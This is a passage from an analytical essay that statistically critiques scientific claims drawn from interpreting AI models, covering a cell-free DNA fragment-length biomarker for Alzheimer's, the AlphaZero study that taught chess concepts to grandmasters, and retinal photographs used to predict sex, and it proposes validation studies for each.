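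The claim that fragment length generalizes better than methylation is weaker. The difference between 0.78 and 0.55 is 0.23, and if the two estimates had independent errors, its 95 percent interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.53. Both classifiers scored the same 25 people, so some of the errors may cancel, and a paired comparison, which Goodfire doesn't report, could give a narrower interval. The gain from adding methylation, from 0.78 to 0.84, amounts to about nine of the 156 pairs, too few to support the claim that the signals are additive.

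Other studies of methylation have had mixed results. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared the cell-free DNA of 35 patients and 35 healthy controls and found 102 positions where methylation differed. *Plasma cell-free DNA methylation marks for episodic memory impairment*, a pilot study of Finnish twins, found no significant markers of memory performance. The twin study's result is consistent with Goodfire's, but according to the paper, it was partly due to a sequencing method that covered too little of the genome.

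The 11 measurements also have a plausible explanation. Several concern fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, and some come from regions within 10,000 base pairs of genes linked to Alzheimer's. Goodfire says researchers still have to establish whether the regions control those genes. At Duke, a plausible set of genes made the cisplatin test look sound when it wasn't, so it would help to know how often 11 regions drawn at random from the 354 lie near genes linked to Alzheimer's. They might often do so, because the team had restricted the search to cell types relevant to the disease.

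Goodfire acknowledges most of this. It calls the work an early proof of concept, notes that the sample is small and comes from a single area, and says that fragment length may track either real pathology or a confounder. But in its headline, Goodfire says it has identified a new class of biomarkers, which is a considerably stronger claim than those in its limitations section.

### What the selection procedure can and cannot do

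The team used bootstrapping to narrow 2,478 measurements to 11. In each of 100 rounds, it drew a sample of 81 from the 81 people, putting each person back before the next draw, so some people appeared two or three times and about 30 didn't appear at all. The team kept only the measurements that the procedure selected in at least 90 rounds.

This guards against measurements that look good because of two or three unusual patients, since those measurements lose their advantage whenever the draw misses those patients. It doesn't guard against luck spread across the whole group, because every round draws from the same 81 people.

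If none of the 2,478 measurements had anything to do with Alzheimer's, their AUROCs would still vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.065, given 40 patients and 41 controls, and the highest would reach about 0.73. If each round accepted every measurement with an AUROC above 0.6 or below 0.4, about 15 of them would pass in 90 or more rounds. With limits of 0.65 and 0.35, only one or two would. Goodfire doesn't state the rule it applied within each round, so nobody outside the team can tell which case is closer. The team could find out by repeatedly shuffling the diagnoses among the 81 people, rerunning the whole procedure and counting the measurements that pass.

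Almost all the evidence therefore comes from the 25 people in OPTIMA. Having eleven survivors is not evidence in itself, and neither is the regression's strong performance on the people it was fitted to.

Before the selection, the team had also converted the measurements to ranks to reduce batch effects. For each person and each measure, it sorted the 354 regions from lowest to highest and kept only their positions. Suppose a person's fragments average 165 base pairs in region A, 168 in region B and 172 in region C. If an extraction kit shortens every fragment by 5 base pairs, the averages become 160, 163 and 167, but the ranks stay the same. Ranking one patient's regions requires no one else's data, so the classifier meets McShane and colleagues' requirement that a test work for one patient at a time.

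Ranking fails if the disturbance affects some regions more than others. Suppose short fragments make up 20 percent of the DNA from region A and 22 percent from region B. White blood cells then burst in the tube and release long pieces of DNA. If these pieces now make up 5 percent of the DNA from A and 20 percent from B, the share of short fragments falls to 19 percent in A and 17.6 percent in B, so the two regions swap ranks.

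Ranking also changes what the biomarker is, because it removes any difference in fragment length that affects the whole genome. The classifier can detect that fragments in certain regions are unusually short compared with those in other regions of the same person's DNA, but not that the person's fragments are shorter overall. "Fragment length" is therefore an imprecise name for the biomarker, and a laboratory that compared only average lengths in patients and controls would be testing a different claim.

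### What else changes the length of a fragment

Fragment length is especially vulnerable to confounding because many things can alter it between the blood draw and sequencing. Laboratories call these pre-analytical factors.

Delays in processing blood can also affect the DNA measured in it. Many clinics collect blood in tubes containing EDTA, which prevents clotting but doesn't preserve white blood cells. *The Position of Circulating Tumor DNA in the Clinical Management of Colorectal Cancer* explains that these cells soon burst and release their own DNA, and recommends separating the plasma within four hours. For longer delays, *The Potential of cfDNA as Biomarker* recommends tubes with chemicals that stabilize the cells. In *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis*, researchers examined 219 clinical samples and found shorter fragments in plasma processed immediately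 than in archived plasma. They suspected that burst cells had added longer DNA to the archived samples.

The choice of tube seems to matter less if staff process the blood in time. The same study drew blood from 23 healthy volunteers into EDTA tubes, processed within an hour, and stabilizing tubes, processed after one or three days, and found no significant difference in fragment size. *Characterization of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Integrity Using Droplet-Based Digital PCR* also found no effect of the tube in eight samples, and *Combining variant detection and fragment length analysis improves detection* found none in nine patients with lung cancer. These groups are small, however. *Evaluation of automatic cell free DNA extraction metrics* tabulates 27 pre-analytical studies and calls their conclusions somewhat contradictory because few tested the same combination of tube, delay and extraction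 method.

Extraction kits, which separate the DNA from the rest of the plasma, have a clearer effect. The comparison with 23 volunteers also tested seven kits and found that fragment size varied significantly between them. *The Minimal Residual Disease Using Liquid Biopsies in Hematological Malignancies* explains that kits with a membrane favour fragments longer than 600 base pairs, while kits with magnetic beads yield shorter ones. Laboratories can measure this bias by adding DNA fragments of known length to plasma and checking how much of each length a kit recovers. Devonshire and colleagues did this with fragments of 115, 461 and 1,448 base pairs for *Towards standardisation of cell-free DNA measurement in plasma* (2014). *The impact of preanalytical variables on the analysis of cell-free DNA* (2024) notes that two of the four kits in that comparison recovered short fragments better than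 one of the other two.

Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which healthy people had more DNA fragments of 70 to 150 base pairs half an hour after a meal, and fewer two hours after it. Age has little effect on the overall distribution of fragment lengths, but it seems to change how much DNA comes from particular parts of the genome, which could matter for a classifier that compares regions.

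None of this biases the result unless patients and controls differ in how their blood was handled or when they ate. Such differences could easily arise. Suppose patients give blood at a memory clinic in the morning and a courier takes it to the laboratory at noon, while healthy volunteers give theirs in the afternoon at a research centre with its own centrifuge. The patients' white blood cells then have several more hours to burst. Matching for age and sex, as the Oxford study did, doesn't remove this difference.

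The OPTIMA result makes a pure handling artifact less likely, because the artifact would have had to occur in both cohorts and change the same regions in the same direction. But both cohorts come from Oxford, and dementia studies often recruit patients through clinics and healthy people in other ways, so samples from the two groups could have been handled differently in both cohorts. Goodfire does not report tube types, delays or extraction kits for either cohort. The companies could easily publish a table of these for patients and controls, which would be more informative than a more precise AUROC.

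Decoding Bio's *BioByte 127*, a newsletter summary of the original Pleiades preprint, reports that Prima Mente compared human DNA with quality-control DNA to see which contained a clinically useful signal, and found it in the human DNA. This makes some artifacts of the sequencing machine a less likely explanation for the signal. But the check can't detect the effects of leaving samples in tubes at a clinic, because quality-control DNA doesn't go through that step.

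### Two readings of the Parkinson's result

The team also ran its final classifier on people with and without Parkinson's disease. The AUROC was 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. An interval that narrow suggests the data set had a hundred or more people, at least four times as many as OPTIMA.

Goodfire takes this to mean that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's rather than a general sign of neurodegeneration, which would help doctors tell Alzheimer's from Parkinson's. The result is evidence against some confounders. If the classifier responded to frailty, or to the stress of visiting a neurologist, it should also have picked out many of the Parkinson's patients.

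But the classifier would also have scored about 0.5 if it had learned a quirk of how the Oxford researchers collected blood from their Alzheimer's patients, because the Parkinson's samples wouldn't share that quirk. The same would have happened if a different kit or tube had scrambled the ranks so badly that the classifier no longer worked on anyone.

The Parkinson's data set has no positive control. If it had included 50 Alzheimer's patients whose blood the same staff had collected and processed in the same way, and the classifier had detected Alzheimer's in them but not in the Parkinson's patients, Goodfire's interpretation would be much more convincing. Without them, we can't tell whether the classifier is specific to Alzheimer's or just doesn't work on this data set.

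### Would anyone have thought of it without the model?

Cancer researchers have studied DNA fragment length for more than a decade. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to a 2012 patent based on the shorter fragments in cancer patients' blood. In *Fragment size and level of cell-free DNA provide prognostic information* (2018), the median fragment was 176.5 base pairs long in healthy controls, 170 in patients with locally advanced pancreatic cancer and 167 in those whose cancer had spread. In 2019, a widely cited study by Cristiano and colleagues used fragment patterns across the genome to detect several kinds of cancer.

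Earlier studies had also examined cell-free DNA fragments in people with brain conditions. In *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (2020), Cui, Du and colleagues compared 48 people who had just had a stroke with 20 healthy people. *Fragmentation patterns and personalized sequencing of cell‐free DNA in urine and plasma* (2021) studied patients with brain tumours, and its controls for the urine analysis included people with Parkinson's disease.

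Two reviews published before Goodfire's announcement discuss cell-free DNA fragmentation in Alzheimer's. Liu and colleagues describe an exploratory study in which patients and healthy elderly people had similar amounts of cell-free DNA, but the patients had significantly less of it at the fragment-length peaks near 166 and 500 base pairs. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, from August 2025, also suggests that differences in fragmentation could help diagnose the disease.

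Goodfire writes that nobody had systematically applied fragmentomics to Alzheimer's. This may be fair, since the two reviews describe simple comparisons between patients and healthy people, not a classifier built from hundreds of regions. But "novel class of biomarkers" is an overstatement, because at most the 11 regional measurements and their combination are new.

The team also relied on the cancer literature when it chose its seven measures. A researcher with the same sequencing data but no access to Pleiades could have listed the few things people measure in cell-free DNA (methylation, fragment length, the letters at the fragments' ends, and the tissue of origin) and tried each on the 81 people. With only four or five classes of measure to try, she would have reached fragment length quickly.

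In its discussion, Goodfire more modestly, and reasonably, describes its contribution as triage, meaning that the model's internals suggested which hypothesis to test first. The team expected methylation to dominate, the SAE pointed to length, and length did better in OPTIMA, at least nominally. How much work this saves depends on the number of hypotheses. Triage would be far more useful in a field with thousands of plausible candidates and expensive experiments than in one with few enough candidates to list in a spreadsheet. To measure the benefit, the companies could ask several cell-free DNA specialists to rank the same candidates without seeing the model, then compare their rankings with the SAE's.

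### A study that could settle it

Goodfire says in its account for customers that the biomarkers are undergoing experimental validation and that a publication will follow. As of early December 2026, that publication does not seem to have appeared, and no outside group seems to have reported confirming the biomarkers or failing to replicate them. Prima Mente has presented Pleiades itself at a machine learning conference, in *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* (2026), but the abstract covers DNA tasks and mentions no Alzheimer's result. GEN reports that the company is using Pleiades in SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK. That study could supply suitable patients, but testing Pleiades there would not by itself test the 11 measurements.

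A decisive study could follow the Institute of Medicine's process, with a few additions for this particular claim:

1. **Lock the classifier.** The team publishes the 11 measurements, their weights and the software that computes them. It also has to publish the full list of 354 regions, because removing even one of them could change the ranks of the others.
2. **Recruit before diagnosis.** Five or more hospitals in different regions enrol people who come in with memory problems, and take their blood before anyone knows what is wrong. Patients who turn out to have Alzheimer's and those who don't will then have given blood in the same rooms, at the same times of day and into the same tubes. Doctors establish the diagnosis later with amyloid scans or spinal fluid.
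3. **Record and vary the handling.** Staff note each person's last meal, the tube and the delay. For 30 volunteers, they also fill two tubes, process one within an hour and leave the other for a day. If the delay moves the classifier's score as much as Alzheimer's does, the test has a serious problem, even if it works in this study.
4. **Randomize and blind the laboratory work.** A laboratory with no stake in the result extracts and sequences the samples in random order, with cases and controls in every batch. It sends the scores to a statistician, who alone holds the diagnoses.
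5. **Run negative controls.** The statistician checks whether the score predicts the hospital or the delay among people without Alzheimer's. She also draws 1,000 random sets of 11 measurements from the 2,478, fits each to the original 81 people and tests it on the new ones.
6. **Run p-tau217 on the same blood.** Its accuracy is already well established, so it serves as a positive control as well as a competitor.

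The study should include people with Parkinson's and other brain diseases as a separate group, to provide the comparison that the earlier Parkinson's result lacked.

How many people would this take? In 1982, James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUROC. If *A* is the AUROC, *m* the number of cases and *n* the number of controls, then

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*mn*)

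*Q*₁ is the probability that two random cases both score higher than one random control, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one random case scores higher than two random controls. Hanley and McNeil approximated them as *A*/(2 − *A*) and 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). The formula needs these terms because each person appears in many case-control pairs. With 160 cases and 160 controls there are 25,600 pairs, but one unusual person affects 160 of them, so the pairs carry much less information than 25,600 independent comparisons would.

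For an AUROC of 0.78, *A*² is 0.608, *Q*₁ is 0.639 and *Q*₂ is 0.684. With 160 cases and 160 controls, the top of the fraction is

0.172 + 159 × 0.031 + 159 × 0.075 ≈ 17.05

With 160 cases and 160 controls, the standard error is 0.0258, so the 95 percent interval is ±0.051, or 1.96 standard errors either way. With 164 of each, it is just under ±0.05. With 12 cases and 13 controls, the same formula gives ±0.19, close to the interval Goodfire reported for OPTIMA.

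A study with about 330 people could distinguish an AUROC of 0.78 from a much weaker signal. If the true value were 0.6, the interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.66. The study would also settle the comparison with methylation, since a difference of 0.23 would be far outside the margin of error. With five hospitals, each would contribute about 33 cases and 33 controls, giving an interval of ±0.11, which is too wide to judge the result at any single hospital. But the statistician can compare cases only with controls from the same hospital and then combine the results. Some samples will fail in the laboratory, so the hospitals should recruit perhaps 180 cases and 180 controls in total.

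If the locked classifier scores 0.78 again, does so within hospitals, and beats 95 percent of the random sets, the regional pattern is a real sign of Alzheimer's, whatever its cause. If the random sets do just as well, fragment length carries a signal, but these 11 measurements and the genes near them aren't special. If the classifier falls to 0.5 while p-tau217 scores above 0.9, the claim has failed, and bad samples can't explain the failure. If both do badly, there is a problem with the blood or the diagnoses, and the study can't be used to judge either test.

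At 0.78, the classifier would still be far less accurate than p-tau217, so doctors would have no reason to use it unless it added information. The preprint *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) reports that the full model adds information to leading protein markers. The 11 measurements need to be tested separately for this, which the same study could do at little extra cost.

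To learn whether the pattern comes before the illness, researchers would need blood taken from people while they were still healthy. LabMedica's *Blood Test for Early Alzheimer's Detection Could Help Slow Disease Progression* describes one such collection of 775 samples, gathered over up to 12 years, which a research centre in Kansas is supplying to validate a rival test that measures methylation in cell-free DNA. Before measuring fragment length in those samples, researchers would need to find out how long each one sat before the plasma was separated and how long it had been frozen.

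## Does teaching a concept to experts show that it is real?

A laboratory can measure fragment length in a blood sample even if nobody there understands why it matters. Other concepts are harder to measure. No instrument can detect a plan in chess, for example. Some researchers have therefore tested concepts by teaching them to people and seeing whether those people get better at the task.

Experts who improve after being taught a concept have probably learned something, but what they learned may be false. Suppose the wheat researcher shows twenty agronomists the photographs on which feature 212 is most active, and they learn to look for a pale stripe. On new photographs from the same greenhouse, the share of plants they classify correctly rises from 50 to 80 percent. On photographs taken in daylight on a farm, it falls back to 50 percent, because the stripe was glare from the greenhouse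 lamps.

The best-known experiment of this kind is the AlphaZero study by Schut and colleagues.

### How the AlphaZero study extracted its concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who is winning. The search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, and ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if a concept motivates a plan, it should be more strongly present in the network's activations along the preferred line than along a rejected one.

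They represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a position's score for the concept, *v*·*z*. They then looked for the weights that solve this problem:

minimize |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … subject to *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ denotes the activations *t* moves into the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ those *t* moves into a rejected line. Minimizing the total keeps most weights at zero, which is meant to exclude irrelevant information. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy all the conditions as written, so a working program must require a minimum gap between the two lines, such as 1.

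Suppose a layer has only three activations. After one move, the first is 4 higher in the preferred line than in the rejected one, the second is 2 higher, and the third is the same. After two moves, the first is 3 lower, the second is again 2 higher, and the third is 1 higher. With a minimum gap of 1, the solution is a weight of 0.5 on the second activation and zero on the other two, because only the second is higher in the preferred line both times.

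Schut and colleagues also included rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines the search rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

Finding weights that satisfy the conditions is almost no evidence of a concept. The layer Schut and colleagues used most has 16,384 activations, each with its own weight, while a line ten moves deep with a few alternatives gives only some dozens of conditions. With so many weights to adjust, a solution will nearly always exist, just as a weighted sum of ten genes can reproduce any pattern in ten patients. Schut and colleagues expected many of their candidate concepts to be familiar ideas or to fit only a single position.

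To improve their chances of finding concepts new to humans, the researchers chose positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 percent against the weaker. The researchers also compared how many independent directions the activations covered in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games, as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. In the layer with 16,384 activations, the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for the grandmasters. This 5 percent difference is consistent with AlphaZero's games containing something extra, but a direction need not correspond to any idea that a player could use.

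### The student network and the novelty score

For each candidate concept, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same weights separate the preferred line from a rejected one. They needed a student that could play chess but had not learned the concept, so they picked the latest version of AlphaZero saved during training that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained this student to match the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on others.

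Schut and colleagues report that the 20 percent requirement removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. That figure seems to reflect mostly how rarely an earlier version disagreed that strongly with the finished one. It doesn't mean that a student tried to learn all those concepts and failed.

The control was another copy of the student, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copy trained on prototypes learned to handle new prototypes much faster than the control. After 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Positions chosen with a random list of weights brought no improvement. This test resembles the comparison with random gene sets, and it makes chance an unlikely explanation for the concepts that passed.

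However, students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Part of the benefit was therefore general, perhaps because positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagree make good lessons whatever concept they illustrate. A stricter control would train students on positions where the two versions disagree but which don't fit the concept's weights.

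The student's score also measures only how well the student copies AlphaZero, so the student could learn a mistake just as easily. Superhuman programs do make systematic mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes how an amateur could defeat a top Go program by slowly encircling its stones in a way the program misjudged.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues found the main directions along which activations vary in AlphaZero's games, and did the same for human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the first *k* directions of each set:

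novelty score = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

Suppose a concept has the weights (1, 2), and *k* is 1. If human games vary mainly along the first axis, the best reconstruction is (1, 0), with a squared error of 4. If AlphaZero's games vary mainly along the second axis, the best reconstruction is (0, 2), with a squared error of 1. The novelty score is the difference, 3. A concept passed the filter only if its score was positive for every *k* tried. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

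The score is probably biased towards rating concepts as new, because the concepts came from AlphaZero's games and will tend to fit directions found in those games. To get a null baseline, the team could extract familiar concepts from AlphaZero's games by the same method and count how many are rated as new. The score is also based only on what grandmasters play, and a player may understand an idea but avoid it because it is hard to carry out with ten minutes left on the clock.

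### Four grandmasters and about a hundred puzzles

Schut and colleagues then taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player received three or four concepts that no other player received. In phase 1, the player solved four puzzles per concept. In phase 2, the player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, the player solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The team randomly split the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

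An earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that the players worked at home, with about two hours for each test and one hour for study. The team marked a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong. This prevents lucky guesses from counting but makes the score partly a matter of judgement, so whoever marks the answers should ideally not know which phase they come from.

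All four players improved, from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58 percent, 25 to 42 percent and 38 to 44 percent. The journal version gives the number of puzzles, from which one can calculate a p-value for each player:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | about 0.7 |

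(The preprint's 44 percent for the fourth player is 7 out of 16. With 15 puzzles, it would be 47 percent.)

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Nearly half of the gain came from the first player, who had scored zero before the lesson and so could not do worse. The combined p-value is about 0.03 if all the answers are treated as independent, but they aren't, because a player who misses one puzzle about a concept is likely to miss others about it.

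Counting concepts instead of puzzles avoids some of this problem. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 3. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would leave almost no doubt that the players improved. But with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be lower than about 0.32. Even at 0.32, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.15 to 1.5 puzzles. The players probably improved, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

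Differences in puzzle difficulty add to the uncertainty. Suppose a concept has eight puzzles, four that a player can always solve and four that she never can. If the puzzles are split evenly at random, phase 3 gets at least three of the solvable ones about 24 percent of the time. Her score would then rise by two or more puzzles even if she had learned nothing. Schut and colleagues could have reduced this problem by giving several players the same concepts and reversing the order of the two tests for half of them.

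### Why the grandmasters may have improved

A larger sample would show more precisely how much the grandmasters improved, but without a control group it wouldn't show why. The student network was compared with a control group trained on unrelated positions, but the grandmasters had no such comparison. The journal version discusses this weakness more openly than the preprint but doesn't add a control group. Later work by Lomasov and colleagues didn't involve teaching anyone, and no study seems to have repeated the grandmaster test with a control.

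Without a control group, the improvement could be due to what Schut and colleagues call priming. The solutions they describe in detail begin with quiet moves. In one puzzle, most players would attack the black king with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying a dozen such solutions, a grandmaster might start looking for slow, unnatural moves in every puzzle and score better without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level routinely look for hidden ideas and are arguably harder to prime. This is plausible, but a control group would provide stronger evidence against priming.

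People can also learn from a strong program without anyone extracting concepts from it. Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a course page on interpretability, summarizes a study of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, which found that the quality of their decisions rose after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in 2016. The grandmasters in the chess study also saw AlphaZero's lines of play, so they might have learned as much from lines picked at random. The course page calls the grandmaster experiment "the ultimate test" and lists it as a "controlled study", which overstates how much the experiment can prove.

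A better experiment would have half the players study concept A and half study concept B, then test everyone on new puzzles for both. Priming would raise both scores in both groups. If the A group improves mainly on A and the B group mainly on B, each group has learned something specific to its concept.

Suppose players who study the right concept go on to solve 47 percent of the puzzles, while players who study unrelated AlphaZero positions solve 36 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting this difference would require about 310 answers per group, or 26 players in each group attempting 12 puzzles each. The number needed would be somewhat higher because answers from the same player are related. The world has well over a thousand grandmasters, and Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles from the human test, so other researchers could run this comparison.

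### Ground truth is cheap in chess

In the human test, a move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. According to the preprint, some puzzles had other viable moves, so a grandmaster could lose a point for a good move. A rising score shows that the players became better at predicting AlphaZero. They may also have become better at chess, because AlphaZero's moves are usually excellent, but the score doesn't measure that directly.

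That question is easy to test in chess. In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The detour lets White sacrifice the queen later. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better after the sacrifice if the black pawn has moved, but is losing if it hasn't. Anyone can put the pawn back on its original square and check this in a few minutes with a different chess engine, or have two engines play a hundred games from each position. This is an experiment on the game itself, comparable to moving the lamps in the greenhouse. In Alzheimer's research, a comparable check takes hundreds of patients and several years.

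Confirming that every move is strong wouldn't show that the positions share one idea, as the concept implies, because each solution could be strong for its own reasons. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element in their examples isn't immediately clear. They describe one concept as using tactical threats for long-term, often defensive aims, and connect it to known concepts such as gaining space. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", but these comments are about individual moves. The experiment with concepts A and B would also test whether the positions share an idea. If the positions for A have nothing in common, studying some of them shouldn't help with the others any more than studying the positions for B does.

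### Telling sex from a photograph of the eye

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, are a useful comparison because people can score the answers without relying on the model. Ophthalmologists use these photographs to look for disease and normally can't tell from them whether the patient is male or female. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million retinal images, and it could predict the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.97.

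Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated this result. Other groups soon did, with lower scores. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on about 176,000 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that this network had an AUROC of 0.93 and that its accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 percent on external data. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, obtained an AUROC of 0.80 in a mixed group of clinic patients. So the photographs do contain information about sex, although part of the early success may have depended on the particular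 data sets.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what the sign is and teach it to people. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUROC was 0.66 on test images from a public data set and 0.73 on test images from a Vancouver hospital. A network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.
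2. They looked at saliency maps and at images altered to look more male or more female to the network. From these they drew 14 hypotheses, most of them about more prominent blood vessels in men.
3. They measured all 14 properties in 100 new photographs. Nine differed significantly in the expected direction.
4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs and corrected for multiple tests. Five differences remained. In men, the vessels were longer in total, with more branches and more branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

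The saliency maps relied partly on guided backpropagation, which can produce nearly the same picture when much of the network is random. This does little harm here because Delavari and colleagues used the maps only to suggest hypotheses, which they then tested on new photographs of eyes. A bad map could have wasted their time on a false hypothesis, but it couldn't have made that hypothesis pass the test.

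Their results also show how selection inflates effects. The average number of vessel branches in men and women differed by 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs and by 0.27 in the next 400. The other four confirmed differences shrank too.

The evidence is weaker for some of the five differences than for others, and two of the corrected p-values were just under 0.05 (0.045 and 0.048). The 500 photographs seem to come from about 367 patients, so many patients contributed both eyes, and two eyes from one person are not independent evidence. All 500 came from the Vancouver hospital that supplied part of the training data, so they are a held-out split, not an independent cohort. The records didn't include ethnicity, which is related to how dark the retina looks. If the men and women in this sample differed in ethnic background, that difference could explain the darker area around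 the disc.

### What people learned in fifteen minutes

Delavari and colleagues then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of eye photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs, one male eye and one female eye, and picked the male one without being told whether the answer was right. They then took a 15-minute lesson, which included a short presentation of the discovered differences and 50 practice pairs, with the correct answer shown after each pair. After the lesson, they did another 100 trials.

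| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Luck is not a reasonable explanation for an average gain of 14 percentage points across 57 participants. The correct answer was the patient's recorded sex, not the network's prediction. This is a major advantage over the chess study, because people who had learned only to imitate the network's mistakes would not have improved.

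It is unclear from the main text whether any photographs from the practice pairs reappeared in the final test, where participants could have remembered them. If none did, the result shows that participants had learned a real difference between male and female eyes, at least among patients like these. The score is the chance of picking the male eye from a mixed pair, so it is directly comparable with an AUROC. Participants scored 0.66, about the same as the network on the public data set.

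The result still doesn't show that the participants used the five differences they had been taught, and a rough calculation suggests that they may have used other cues too. The strongest of the five alone would produce an AUROC of about 0.58. All five together would reach about 0.65 if they were independent, but three of them measure much the same thing about the vessels, so the true figure is probably lower. The participants did slightly better by eye, without software to count branches, though the estimates are imprecise enough that this could be chance. But people who see 50 pairs with the right answers could also learn cues that nobody mentioned. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes some candidates, including a more oval disc and stronger green and blue tones in women.

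A group that received only the practice pairs would show how much the presentation contributed. Another group could hear a false description, such as that women have more vessel branches, and then practise on the same pairs. If it improved as much as the group given the true description, the improvement came from the feedback. The 2023 experiment had neither group. A 2025 follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, extended the work to eyes damaged by diabetes, but its purpose was to look for sex differences in the disease.

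The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage, either before or after the lesson. Delavari and colleagues compare this with earlier research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, which professionals take years to master. Novices could do it about as well as professionals once somebody had pointed out the right feature. This is encouraging for learning from models, because finding the sign may be harder than learning to see it. But it also means that expert judgement isn't much protection against a false sign. The ophthalmologists had no basis for recognizing one, because nothing in their training concerned how eyes differ by sex.

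### From a teachable concept to a true one

Teaching can show that people can learn and use a concept. It is evidence that the concept is true only when the test checks people's answers against real outcomes and uses cases from a source that played no part in the discovery. The retina study checked answers against real outcomes but did not use cases from an independent source. The chess study's human test met neither condition, although the rules of chess would make it easy to check answers against real outcomes.

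As a simple next step, Delavari and colleagues could teach the same retina lesson, unchanged, to new participants and test them on photographs from hospitals in several countries that used other cameras. Comparison groups would receive feedback alone or the false description. Better still, the team could run the software that measures the five properties, also unchanged, on the same photographs. That would test the differences themselves, without depending on how well people can see them. If men had more vessel branches than women at all these hospitals, that would be a real difference between their eyes, whether or not anyone could learn to see it.

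The same holds for most biomarkers. The Alzheimer's classifier multiplies 11 ranked measurements by 11 weights, which no doctor could do by looking at a list of DNA fragments. If it passes a proper trial, it will be a true sign of the disease, even though nobody can learn to read it by eye and a teachability requirement would have excluded it.

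## What can proofs, equations and experiments confirm?

As in the retina study, misreading a model does no lasting harm if somebody then checks the idea without relying on the model. Mathematicians can do this with a proof, physicists by comparing an equation with new observations, and chemists with an experiment.

### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop of string in space. Two knots count as the same if someone could pull one into the shape of the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that don't change when a knot is pulled into another shape. Some are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number written σ. Others are geometric. The space around many knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, in which volumes and lengths have definite values.

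Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered relationship between the two kinds of invariant. They looked for it in four steps:

1. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a long list of geometric invariants. It was right 78 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 25 percent.
2. They used attribution to find the invariants that mattered most to the predictions. Three stood out, and they did so across ten retrainings.
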